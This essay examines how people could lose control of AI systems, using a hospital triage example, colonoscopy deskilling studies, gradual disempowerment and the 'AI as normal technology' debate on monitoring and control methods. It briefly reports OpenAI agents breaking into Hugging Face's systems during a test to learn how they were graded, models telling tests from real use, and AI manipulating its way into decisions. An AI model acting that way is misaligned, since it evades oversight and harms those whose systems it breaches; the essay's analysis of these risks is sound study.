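Chin and colleagues use "control" to mean setting and achieving goals, and they divide it into four parts. One of their examples is a thermostat that keeps an office within 2°C of 20°C.

Somebody has to set a system's goal and be able to change it. A thermostat can't do this, so if the owner of an office starts storing wine there, she has to choose a new temperature.

Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat, for example, repeatedly measures the temperature, compares it with the target and switches the heating on or off. The deciding step needs a good model of whatever the system is trying to affect. Concepts matter to this step because a system can't respond to a difference that its model leaves out.

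The system needs enough capacity to cope with disturbances. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this capacity requisite variety. A small heater will fail in a blizzard, and so will a powerful one if its owner has capped its output to save fuel. Chin and colleagues therefore distinguish what a system can do from what it will do.

Finally, the goals of the parts have to fit the goal of the whole. If a delivery company pays its drivers a bonus for scanning parcels at the customer's address, some drivers might scan the parcels and keep them.

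An organisation can delegate details without losing control of the results. A delivery company doesn't control how its drivers turn the wheel, but it can still get its parcels delivered. Chin and colleagues cite Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which an organisation has to give up control over details to keep control of the results. A hospital that lets software sort its patients, for example, may gain more control over whether they survive.

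### The four parts at a triage desk

Suppose a hospital lets software decide which emergency patients see a doctor first. Nurses used to make this decision, and they considered a case urgent if waiting would harm the patient. The software learned from old records to predict which patients would need intensive care. The two criteria usually agree, but a toddler who has swallowed a button battery may look well while the battery burns her esophagus. Nurses always rushed such children to a doctor, so few of the children in the records needed intensive care, and the software puts her near the back of the queue.

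Alignment is the first of the four parts to fail, because the software's goal differs from the hospital's from the start. This does little harm as long as nurses look at every patient. Sensing fails next, when staff start to watch the ranking on the screen instead of the waiting room. They know that a swallowed battery is an emergency, but the screen shows them only a low-priority patient. Capacity fails later, if the hospital employs fewer triage nurses and those who remain can't re-sort a full waiting room by hand. The ability to set goals fails last. The managers may decide that "urgent" should mean something else, but their decision has no effect if only the supplier can change the software and nobody can do triage without it.

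The order depends partly on how one describes the failure. Chin and colleagues make this point about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. The seal lacked the capacity to cope with the cold, but NASA's goal of launching often also conflicted with launching safely.

Software could also strengthen a hospital's control. A paramedic who finds several critical patients at once may not know whom to treat first, and a quick ranking would help. On most days the hospital may have better control than before, which gives it a good reason to rely on the software more.

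### Passive and active loss of control

The triage software could cause a passive loss of control rather than an active one, because it doesn't resist human control. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) take this distinction from the 2025 International AI Safety Report and describe passive loss of control as occurring when people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

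The 2026 edition defines loss of control as general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition. "Extremely costly" could cover many cases of passive loss, since people may be able to switch a system off but unable to bear the consequences. But *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* uses the definition to single out catastrophic risks, so one hospital with a triage problem would not qualify, though it would under Chin and colleagues' definition.

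The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growing experimental evidence of deception, such as models that can tell a test from real use, but says there is too little evidence to determine reliably whether today's abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control. Most of this evidence concerns active loss of control. Passive loss depends at least as much on what people do as on what the systems do.

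Control would pass to AI systems in steps. A system does better than people at a task, so checking its work looks wasteful. People who no longer do the task lose their skill at it. Competitors delegate too, so nobody wants to slow down, and by then it is hard to go back. Barrett and colleagues point out that a system can become dangerous even when every component behaves as its designers intended. Similarly, the people in this sequence may each make a sensible decision and still produce a dangerous result together.

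### Why checking stops paying

A made-up example shows how a better system leads people to stop checking it. Suppose a nurse's check costs the hospital $10 per patient and catches 80% of the software's errors. An ordinary triage error costs $1,000 on average. The software's concept of urgency also causes a rarer kind of error, like the one with the toddler, which affects one patient in 10,000 and costs $100,000 each time.

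The saving from a check is the error rate times the cost of an error times 80%. For the rare errors, that is 0.0001 × $100,000 × 0.8 = $8 per patient, however good the software becomes at ordinary cases.

| Ordinary error rate | Saving per check, ordinary errors only | Saving per check, all errors | Is a $10 check worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 | $88 | Yes |
| 2% | $16 | $24 | Yes |
| 0.5% | $4 | $12 | Only if the hospital counts the rare errors |
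| 0.1% | $0.80 | $8.80 | No |

The hospital can measure ordinary errors because they are common. With 20,000 patients a year, it would see only two rare errors, and staff might not recognise them as errors of the same kind. When ordinary errors fall to 0.5%, the hospital would lose $40,000 a year by dropping the checks, although its accounts suggest a saving of $120,000. Nurses would no longer catch most of the rare errors.

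In the last row, checking every patient costs more than it saves, even if the hospital knows about the rare errors. The hospital could check only the patients the software is likely to misjudge, but someone would first have to identify them.

The checks may also get worse. A nurse who finds the software right 199 times out of 200 has little reason to look closely. Chin and colleagues warn that people who use a system for long enough can come to defer to it too much, which is called automation bias. If the nurse caught only 40% of errors instead of 80%, the $12 saving in the third row would fall to $6, and the hospital would be right to stop paying for her checks. Fading skill can therefore be both a cause and a result of dropping the checks.

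### Whether skill fades

The best-known evidence that skill fades comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool.

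The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to a review by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Before the tool was introduced, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding a growth were 31% lower.

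One possible explanation is that the doctors had got used to looking less. Zhou mentions an earlier study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when an AI tool marked growths on colonoscopy videos.

But the Polish study compared two periods without a control group, so something else may have changed between them. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in a comment republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this heavier workload might explain the result. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination stayed almost the same. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection.

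The tools do seem to help while doctors are using them. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether part of that gap exists because the doctors in such trials had become worse at working without AI.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* searched for direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI and found only the Polish study. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

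| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their initial level, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is consistent with a modest loss, but not one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the two studies counted different growths.

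The trial has its own weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. All the doctors also gained experience as the trial went on, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients while working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss of skill may therefore be temporary, but it would still matter if a system failed without warning, because people would have to take over before their skill had time to return.

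There is some evidence that AI can help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI performed better in their later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

The evidence so far doesn't show that AI causes a large or lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy. But the doctors in these studies still held the camera and made the decisions. A nurse who no longer does triage gets no practice, so her skill could fade more than theirs did. None of the studies tested whether people can still spot an error caused by a difference between the AI's concepts and their own.

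### Competition and the cost of going back

Even a hospital that wanted to keep its nurses in practice might find this hard to afford if neighbouring hospitals did not do the same. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* applies this reasoning to decisions in general. In this argument, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand over most of the decisions where competence matters. The systems may also use manipulation to take over decisions that nobody meant to give them. People then lose control of the future, and the outcome is bad by human standards. The argument can also work if AI systems are merely cheaper or faster than people.

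AI Impacts also gives the main counterargument, that people don't generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at its task. No accountant can add as fast as a spreadsheet, but the company still decides how to spend its money. This is a good answer when the owner can judge the result, but a weaker one when the owner relies on the same system to find out how things are going.

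In a comparison quoted by AI Impacts, Ajeya Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no trusted adult to advise him. He can't tell from interviews and references which candidates have his interests at heart, because a dishonest one can seem just as reasonable. He owns the company throughout, but whether he gets what he wants from it depends on whom he happens to hire.

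Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend the worry to whole societies and call it gradual disempowerment. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, incentives could lead the economy, culture and states to drift away from what people want, until people can no longer meaningfully influence outcomes. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to listen to them. It would have less reason if AI systems did most of the work and the companies that owned them paid most of the tax. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's. Their argument applies even if AI systems share human concepts, but the drift would be harder to notice if they didn't.

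People can more easily stop relying on an AI system if they have kept the means to work without it. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried an AI tool for three months and then stopped using it. The unit found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the tool and 41.8% without it. Chin and colleagues report that authorities have in some cases halted live facial recognition after wrongful arrests. Stopping is harder for an organisation that has spent a great deal on a system, and may be impossible if the work is so fully automated that no one can stop or redirect the system.

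The number of organisations that depend on the same system also matters. Chin and colleagues point out that the Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. If a hospital's triage software fails and no nurses there can take over, the hospital can send patients to another one nearby, unless every hospital in the region has bought the same software and let its own nurses go.

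### When a system does what people intend

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that making AI systems do what people intend would not prevent the loss of human agency, by which they mean people's power to control their present and future goals. They object that safety researchers usually treat human intentions as a fixed starting point, when intentions have causes and an influential AI system can become one of them.

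A system can satisfy people's intentions by finding better ways to give them what they want, or by leading them to want things that are easier to provide. If its training rewards only satisfied intentions, both count as success. Suppose the hospital's software also recommends targets to the managers. It recommends ones it can meet, such as a shorter average wait, and the managers are pleased when it meets them. After some years, the managers ask for less than they used to, and nobody proposes a target that the software can't measure, even though it has never given them false information and has done everything they asked.

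Mitelut and colleagues simulated people receiving truthful, non-coercive recommendations from AI systems. Small random biases in the recommendations could grow over time. The simulated people's values changed drastically even when the AI's influence on them was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulation doesn't measure how often this would happen to real people, but it shows that such changes don't require deception or a desire for power.

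Mitelut and colleagues argue that protecting human agency has to be a separate goal for AI systems. Understanding people's intentions would not be enough, even though people want to keep their agency, because a system that treats agency as one preference among many can trade it away. They suggest fixed limits on how far a system may influence people's values. They also think that AI systems, rather than people, will increasingly have to judge what preserves human agency. Safety would then depend on the system's concept of agency, which is the sort of concept Yudkowsky expects to match ours worst.

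Their argument concerns AI that far exceeds human intelligence, and they say it is not about self-driving cars. The argument gives little reason to distrust triage software that only sorts patients. It applies better to systems that advise people on which goals to pursue.

### What aviation and medicine do about it

Pilots have worked with automation for decades without forgetting how to fly. They train in simulators, rehearse emergencies and pass regular tests, and new automation must be shown to work before airlines can rely on it. Medicine is starting to adopt similar methods. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* sets out what doctors need before they adopt AI, how they should train with it and how they should maintain their competence. Commercial flying is still one of the safest ways to travel,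 which is evidence that relying on automation does not always lead to loss of control.

Manual practice should also be a good way to preserve skill in other work. The hospital could have its nurses do triage without the software on one shift in twenty. In the earlier example, checking 5% of patients would cost an average of only 50 cents per patient.

However, practice on this scale would rarely uncover a mismatch. With two rare errors a year and a nurse handling 5% of patients, she would meet such a patient about once in ten years. Staged authority has the same limitation. If the hospital first tried the software on 5,000 patients under full supervision, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no case like the toddler's. The trial would then look like a success, and the hospital would give the software more authority.

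Automation failures in aircraft also tend to be obvious when they happen. Chin and colleagues cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The crew lost control, but they knew at once that something was wrong, and other pilots could later practise for the same failure. A triage system that misjudges a toddler gives no warning. Trainers could add a swallowed battery to the nurses' exercises after hearing of such a case, but nurses can't practise for errors that nobody has discovered.

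Another advantage in aviation is that regulators require every airline to train its pilots, so no airline can undercut the others by skipping the training. Health authorities could impose a similar rule on hospitals. It would be harder to impose on companies that use agents for AI research, because they compete across borders and a company that kept its researchers in practice could fall behind one that didn't.

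## The case that AI remains a tool directed by people

Airlines rely heavily on automation and have kept control of it, and people who hold the tool view expect the same to happen with AI.

The fullest defence of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI to change society greatly, but over decades and in ways that people can influence.

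### Power and intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate, so they replace it with capability and power. Power is the ability to change one's environment. A program that writes excellent prescriptions is very capable, but it has no power over patients until a hospital lets it order drugs.

On this account, people lose control in two steps. Growing capability gives a system power, and the system then uses that power against people's interests. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent the first step. They try to prevent the second through alignment, which here means changing the system itself so that it acts as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability may grow indefinitely, but they think people can decide how much power to give AI systems.

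They also argue that AI will not leave people far behind, because people can use AI too. They expect few tasks to be like chess, where a player working with a chess program can do little better than accept its moves. When a task needs superhuman speed, as controlling a nuclear reactor does, engineers already automate the fast part and keep control of the whole system.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the claim testable by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for control, because a system that could persuade its supervisors to do anything could gain power that nobody meant to give it. That prediction is also hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor discount an experiment in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, because people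 often give to charity willingly.

The comparison with a person using AI works only if that person can judge what the AI tells her. If she can't, she is in the same position as the chess player, and her approval only adds delay.

### Control without alignment

A hospital that wants to stop its software from prescribing a fatal dose could train the software to care about patients, or have a doctor approve every prescription. Narayanan and Kapoor think that debates about control focus too much on these two extremes. Having a doctor check every prescription removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the doctor starts approving prescriptions without checking them, or the hospital loses out to competitors that take more risks.

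People who see AI as a tool directed by people prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere. Auditors can periodically test whether a system meets its stated goals. Monitoring software can alert a person when the system departs from its expected behaviour. The rule of least privilege, from computer security, gives a program only the access it needs for its task. Designers can also make actions reversible, have the system refer uncertain cases to a person, or add engineered limits that stop it whatever its goal.

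These methods do not obviously depend on shared concepts. A cap on the dose works even if the software represents illness very differently from the way people do. But somebody has to decide what counts as expected behaviour, and a monitor that tracks waiting times would not detect the toddler who swallowed a battery.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important. This is a good answer to the fear of a machine that takes every order literally, but a weaker one to rare mismatches, which even the hospital's trial on 5,000 patients would probably miss.

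Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from medicine supports both sides. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that doctors had recognised the illness. Narayanan and Kapoor cite such failures to explain why organisations are slow to adopt complex models for important decisions. They reviewed about 50 uses of prediction, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

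The sepsis tool shows that people can discover a bad proxy by comparing predictions with what happened to patients, without understanding all of a model's concepts. But hospitals were already using the tool when people found that it performed poorly, so the earlier tests had not protected their patients.

### Whether unsafe companies pay

Businesses have often competed by neglecting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor cite American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants, whose owners left others to bear the cost of accidents. They argue that this kind of competition ends once regulation makes companies bear the cost themselves.

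"AI as Normal Technology" uses self-driving cars as its main modern example. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber, whose car killed Elaine Herzberg, had to sell its self-driving unit. The paper attributes these commercial failures partly to poor safety. That is plausible, but the example covers only a few companies, and the paper acknowledges that it is not yet clear how much Tesla's aggressive approach will hurt its business.

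They also discuss a contrasting case, social media companies, which arguably neglected safety for years without paying much for it because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. To see how much this matters, suppose a safeguard costs a company $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1%. It prevents an average of $2 million of harm a year, so it is worth having.

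| What the company has to pay | Expected yearly cost of dropping the safeguard | Does it save money by dropping it? |
|---|---|---|
| All the harm | $2 million | No |
| All the harm, but victims can prove the cause only a quarter of the time | $0.5 million | Yes |
| At most $30 million, because it has no more | $0.6 million | Yes |

Harm from a mismatch in concepts may be closer to the second row than to a car crash. The toddler's parents would know that she had waited too long, but they might never learn that the software's concept of urgency differed from people's. The last row is a problem when an accident could cost more than any company owns. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge something similar. A careless company's eventual closure would be little consolation if the company had already brought down civilisation.

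The law already gives victims some ways to make AI companies pay. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan points out that product liability, negligence and consumer protection laws apply to these companies, and that several judges have let such lawsuits go past the initial stage. *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, suggests that the leading companies hold back dangerous models because they fear lawsuits.

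*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify", and still went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. This suggests that investors don't expect liability to outweigh the profits. It doesn't prove that unsafe behaviour is profitable, since companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves.

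### Where a machine would get its purposes

Other defenders of the tool view focus on its first premise, that AI has only the purposes people give it. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate because they evolved as social animals, for whom status brought advantages. Intelligence does not create this drive, so a machine that never had to compete for survival has no reason to develop it.

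Russell replies that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running and gather resources, even if it has no instinct for survival. For example, a machine can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. LeCun thinks designers can prevent this behavior by building limits into the system's objective. In the design he calls objective-driven AI, a system predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the action that best satisfies that objective.

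Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife across the room. The short route takes 10 seconds and passes close to a person, while the long one takes 15 seconds and passes nobody. If the penalty is 1 point per second plus 100 points for carrying a blade near a person, the short route's penalty is 110 points and the long one's is 15, so the robot takes the long route. In 2025 LeCun restated this proposal and named submission to humans and empathy among the limits that designers should build in.

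The robot still has to recognise a person. If it mistakes someone crouching behind a table for furniture, the short route carries a penalty of only 10 points and the robot will take it. LeCun's design may therefore address the fear that machines will rebel but not the fear that they will misunderstand. He has also argued that large language models are not controllable in this way, so his optimism is mainly about machines that companies have yet to build and offers little support for today's agents.

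In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and he considers the idea that it will decide to kill people a category error. Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, adds that people can unplug today's systems, which depend on humans for electricity, hardware and constant maintenance. But owning a system does not guarantee that it does what the owner wants, and a hospital that has let its triage nurses go would struggle to triage patients if it unplugged its software. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

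Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers could provide very advanced AI abilities as a collection of services instead of a single agent with its own long-term goals. For example, one service might design a drug, another might look for side effects, and another might compare it with existing treatments. Each would have a limited task and budget and would stop when it delivered its result. People would decide what to do with the drug. In his 2025 essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler again argued that being intelligent does not give a system an animal's drives.

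Drexler's approach limits the damage that one system's odd concepts can do, because other services and people examine its results. But the service that looks for side effects could share the blind spots of the one that designed the drug, especially if both use the same underlying model.

### How people direct an agent

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to arrange patients' journeys home. Staff can direct it in several ways, each of which leaves something unsettled.

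| Means of direction | Example | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Arrange transport and medicines for patients a doctor has cleared | The instructions can't mention everything that matters |
| Permissions | The agent can book taxis but can't change prescriptions | It can still cause harm by booking a taxi |
| Approval points | A nurse confirms any journey to an empty home | She may stop looking closely |
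| Withdrawal | Staff switch it off and book by telephone | They need to remember how, and have time |
| Liability | The hospital compensates patients and can sue the supplier | Someone has to trace the harm to the agent |

The best feature of this arrangement is that a doctor still decides who is well enough to leave. The agent needs a patient's address and the time she will be ready, which are much easier to specify than good health.

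Narayanan thinks a lot of work will divide in a similar way. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he splits cognitive work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, including checking it and answering for it. He says that AI now writes most code, but that the number of software engineers is still growing because people decide what to do and deliver the result. Mounk objects that this may reflect the current stage of the technology, and that future companies could organise around AI and need less human judgement.

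Staff can't decide where a person is needed from an agent's success rate alone. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy. Suppose a hospital has two agents that each handle 90% of patient journeys correctly. One always fails with patients in wheelchairs, who make up the other 10%, while the other fails at random. The hospital can give the wheelchair journeys to a nurse and leave the rest to the first agent, but the nurse would have to check every journey the second agent handles.

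### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these practices legal duties for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including software for emergency triage. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

The people a hospital assigns to this job must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse a decision, and to stop the system safely with a button or something similar. Another article requires the hospital to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

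Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. It comes closest to doing so for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for purposes such as policing and border control.

The duties for triage software were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. Article 14 largely does not cover self-driving cars, because separate vehicle laws govern them.

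These rules would help a nurse who sees that the triage ranking is wrong and wants to override it, but they would help much less if she didn't notice the error. The supplier can tell her only about the limitations it knows of, and it may not know that its software misjudges children who have swallowed batteries.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. They were less confident a year later, after hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. The agents were trying to find out how they were being graded.

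*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) acknowledges three earlier errors: too much confidence that companies would take basic precautions, too little attention to risks during development and testing, and an underestimate of how quickly AI could improve at hacking. It maintains that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, but says that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem and will require research, usable tools and changes in how AI companies run themselves. It calls for the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do.

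They still think extra money does more good when companies spend it on control than on alignment. They also think the incident supports their view that problems will appear gradually, because the agents were still bad at hiding their misbehaviour, and far from causing serious harm, when it became public.

The revision weakens the tool view's third premise, that people can limit and test a system without sharing its concepts. They may be able to, but only if they keep developing better methods and use them. The revision also exposes a gap in the original essay, which attributed most of the risk to deployment, where customers and regulators can object. A company that tests a model internally has no customers to satisfy, and outsiders may not know about the test.

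### Why tools turn into agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 that developers should build tools instead of agents. His essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* criticised the organisation now called MIRI for overlooking this option. An agent works out which action would best serve a goal and then takes it. Karnofsky's tool would do the same calculation but show the user the best action, its likely effects and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user.

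Yudkowsky replied that this works for maps because people understand routes and know what they want from them. A plan to cure a disease could have thousands of effects, and the tool would have to select which ones to mention. Selecting them well would require an accurate model of what people care about and what might mislead them. Writing an honest summary would therefore involve much of the same difficulty as making a safe agent.

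The writer Gwern Branwen made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents will be worth more than tools because a tool has to wait for a person. He also argued that agents will be more capable, because a system that chooses its own data, experiments and calculations can learn more than one that relies on people to choose them. He concluded that companies that insist on tools will lose to companies that use agents.

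Waiting for a person to approve each step can make a task take much longer. If a task has 60 steps, the AI needs one minute for each, and a person takes four minutes to notice and approve each one, the task takes five hours instead of one.

| Approval | Time for the task |
|---|---|
| Every step | 5 hours |
| The 5 riskiest steps | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| None | 1 hour |

Approving every step takes five times as long as approving none, so Gwern is right that companies will be tempted to stop doing it. But approving only the five riskiest steps adds just 20 minutes. Defenders of the tool view can therefore give up Karnofsky's strict definition of a tool, because people would still be in charge of the decisions that matter most. Choosing those five steps in advance is difficult, however, since a step that looks harmless to people may have serious consequences.

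Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to be constantly tempted to have AI do larger tasks from beginning to end. But they think the risk will discourage companies from going too far, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) also reject the idea that AI by its nature leads to full automation. Developers could instead put more effort into AI that helps teams of people work better.

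Narayanan and Kapoor's argument shows that companies have a choice, but Gwern's explains why many have chosen agents. The commercial check they rely on also works best against frequent mistakes, and much less well against rare, disastrous ones that may not appear in a company's accounts.

### Filling the gaps in instructions

Even people who keep every approval point have to give the agent instructions, which leave gaps just as employment contracts do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, examines what fills such gaps between people. In one of its examples, a robot that carries boxes across a room may knock over a vase in its path if its reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it.

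She fills the gap because she knows how others would react. Her employer would be angry, a court might make her pay, and most people think it wrong to break other people's things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts work because laws and customs supply the missing terms. An AI system would need some way to learn these terms and give them weight.

People who see AI as a tool also draw on an economic result about jobs with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. A large bonus for the measured duties leads workers to neglect the others, so the employer may do better to pay a flat salary. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that rewards its software for discharging patients, since the software may neglect other parts of their care.

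Defenders of the tool view can reply that people already delegate to things that don't share their concepts. A shepherd relies on a dog that has no concept of ownership or wool prices. Companies pursue profits in ways that no single employee intends, and markets set the price of bread although they have no concept of hunger. If these arrangements can be safe enough, trust doesn't require shared concepts.

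A sheepdog is safe partly because it has little power. It can injure a sheep, but it can't copy itself to every farm in the country. Shepherds also know how dogs tend to go wrong, because people have bred and trained them for thousands of years and dogs change slowly. Owners of AI systems can limit a system's power by restricting its permissions, but they can't come to know its failures as well as shepherds know those of dogs while developers keep replacing models within months.

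Companies sometimes do far more damage than dogs can. But they are made up of people, who usually understand what an order means and may disobey it or report it to the authorities. Courts can fine a company or send its directors to prison. When AI agents replace employees, the company remains liable but loses some of the people who might have refused. The column in the Hindustan Times asks what could restrain AI as shame and disgust restrain people, since programmers can't list every bad act in advance.

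Markets operate within property law, contracts and regulation that people built over centuries, often after something had gone wrong. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers that halt trading, as Narayanan and Kapoor note. Markets can recover from a brief crash, but some decisions people might delegate to AI can't be reversed.

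The comparisons therefore support a limited version of the tool view. People can safely delegate to something that doesn't share their concepts if it has little power, its failings are familiar, or people can correct its mistakes. Language models have an advantage over dogs because their training text contains a lot about why people value vases, though the models may not act on it.

### Description, forecast and advice

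Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI is normal technology" is a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. Many of their critics accept one of these without the others.

Some objections to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology are mostly about the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the job market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* calls the word odd for systems that could think almost as generally as people. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

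A Substack essay also called *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a more serious objection. It criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for moving from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI resembles past technologies, and it calls their view that control needs no technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". The first criticism is only partly fair, because they say their economic and safety arguments are largely separate and that a reader can accept either one alone. They later admitted that better control methods are needed, which brings them closer to their critic on the second point.

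In the guide, they said their forecast was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. They thought researchers were nowhere near this. In a talk published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern of the past.

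This condition looks more likely to be met than it did in 2025. Kornbluh reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system can't remove every limit on its power by improving its own design, because many of those limits are outside the system. For example, a better model still needs permission to treat patients. But that reply depends on people still refusing permission as the model becomes more useful.

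Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to invest in resilience, meaning the ability to cope with unexpected harm. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, reads their thesis as a case for governing AI through normal procedures. Thompson discusses whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), and Narayanan and Kapoor answer him in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They say he accepts their view of jobs but thinks the dangers justify extraordinary measures, including restrictions on what companies may release. They object that such measures restrict companies before any harm has occurred and often bypass democratic processes. They also doubt that the measures would work for long, because rivals can match the leading models within months and AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium that governments could guard.

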